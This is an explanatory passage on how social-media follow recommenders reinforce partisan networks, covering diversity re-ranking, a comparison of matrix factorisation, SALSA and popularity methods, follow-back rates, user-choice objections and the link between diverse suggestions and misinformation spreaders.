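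Removing party from a model will usually make it look less accurate. In an evenly split network with 91% internal links, a randomly chosen co-partisan is 1.82 times as likely to be a contact as a randomly chosen account. A model that used only party would therefore lose 45% of its matches with hidden links if party were removed. Some of that drop would be a real loss to users who prefer co-partisans, but some would only show that the model no longer reproduced their past exposure.

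### Re-ranking suggestions for diversity

A platform can leave the model alone and change the order of its suggestions. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells gave each set of suggestions a combined score:

(1 − λ) × original relevance + λ × diversity of the resulting network

For each user, the re-ranking method took the 100 highest-ranked accounts and moved some of them into the top ten if this raised the score. The parameter λ controls how much relevance counts in that score. The list is unchanged when λ = 0, and relevance is ignored when λ = 1. Accuracy fell as λ increased. In a simulation where users accepted all ten suggestions, a wider range of hashtags spread through more diverse networks.

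Their comparison of standard methods shows that the cost in accuracy can be modest. The last column measures how mixed the network's communities would be if users accepted the suggestions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Suggestions that matched a new contact | Mixing of communities |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | does not apply | 0.146 |
| Matrix factorisation | 6.3% | 0.155 |
| SALSA | 5.8% | 0.166 |
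| Most popular accounts | 2.3% | 0.295 |
| Random accounts | 0.06% | 0.280 |

Replacing matrix factorisation with SALSA would lose 8% of the matches and more than double the increase in mixing. Suggesting the same popular accounts to everyone would mix communities much more but lose 63% of the matches. These communities were identified from the links and may not correspond to parties. The test may also overstate the losses, since it penalises suggestions that users never had a chance to accept. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells cite a study of LinkedIn in which more diverse suggestions were less accurate but were associated with higher engagement.

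Cinus and colleagues tried replacing some suggestions with random accounts, popular accounts or accounts with different opinions. The last option reduced echo chambers most, and replacing even a small share of suggestions reversed the recommender's effect. But the researchers assumed users would accept the replacements, and acknowledged that people may seldom follow someone who disagrees with them.

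The first follow-back experiment gives a rough estimate of how many new follows a platform would lose by suggesting an even mix of co-partisans and counter-partisans instead of only co-partisans. Users followed back about 14% of co-partisans and 5% of counter-partisans. If they accepted suggestions at the same rates, 100 co-partisan suggestions would produce 14 follows, while 100 evenly mixed suggestions would produce 9.5. The platform would lose about a third of the new follows, and 74% of the remaining ones would still be co-partisan.

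Users may reasonably object that they want like-minded accounts and that a platform should not overrule that preference. This objection is strong against a system that hides co-partisans or keeps repeating suggestions users have rejected, but weaker against an even mix of suggestions, which leaves the choice to users and avoids counting their preference twice. An even mix still takes up users' time with accounts they are less likely to want, and it may bring hostile followers to the people suggested. Letting users choose how varied their suggestions are would address much of the objection, though users with the most one-sided networks might be the least likely to choose variety.

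Tommasel and Menczer (2022), in *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, found that recommenders favouring diverse connections suggested more spreaders of misinformation. A diversity score like the one above doesn't measure reliability, so suggesting an account from a distant community can improve the score whatever that account posts.

A platform could filter out unreliable accounts before re-ranking, but this could bring back a political imbalance. In the blocking experiments, the Republican accounts retweeted sources with lower reliability scores than the Democratic accounts did. If a filter removed 10% of left-leaning candidates and 30% of right-leaning ones from an evenly split pool, 56% of the remaining candidates would lean left. The platform could restore an even split by choosing more often from the remaining right-leaning accounts,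 but it would have to decide how much relevance to give up for balance.
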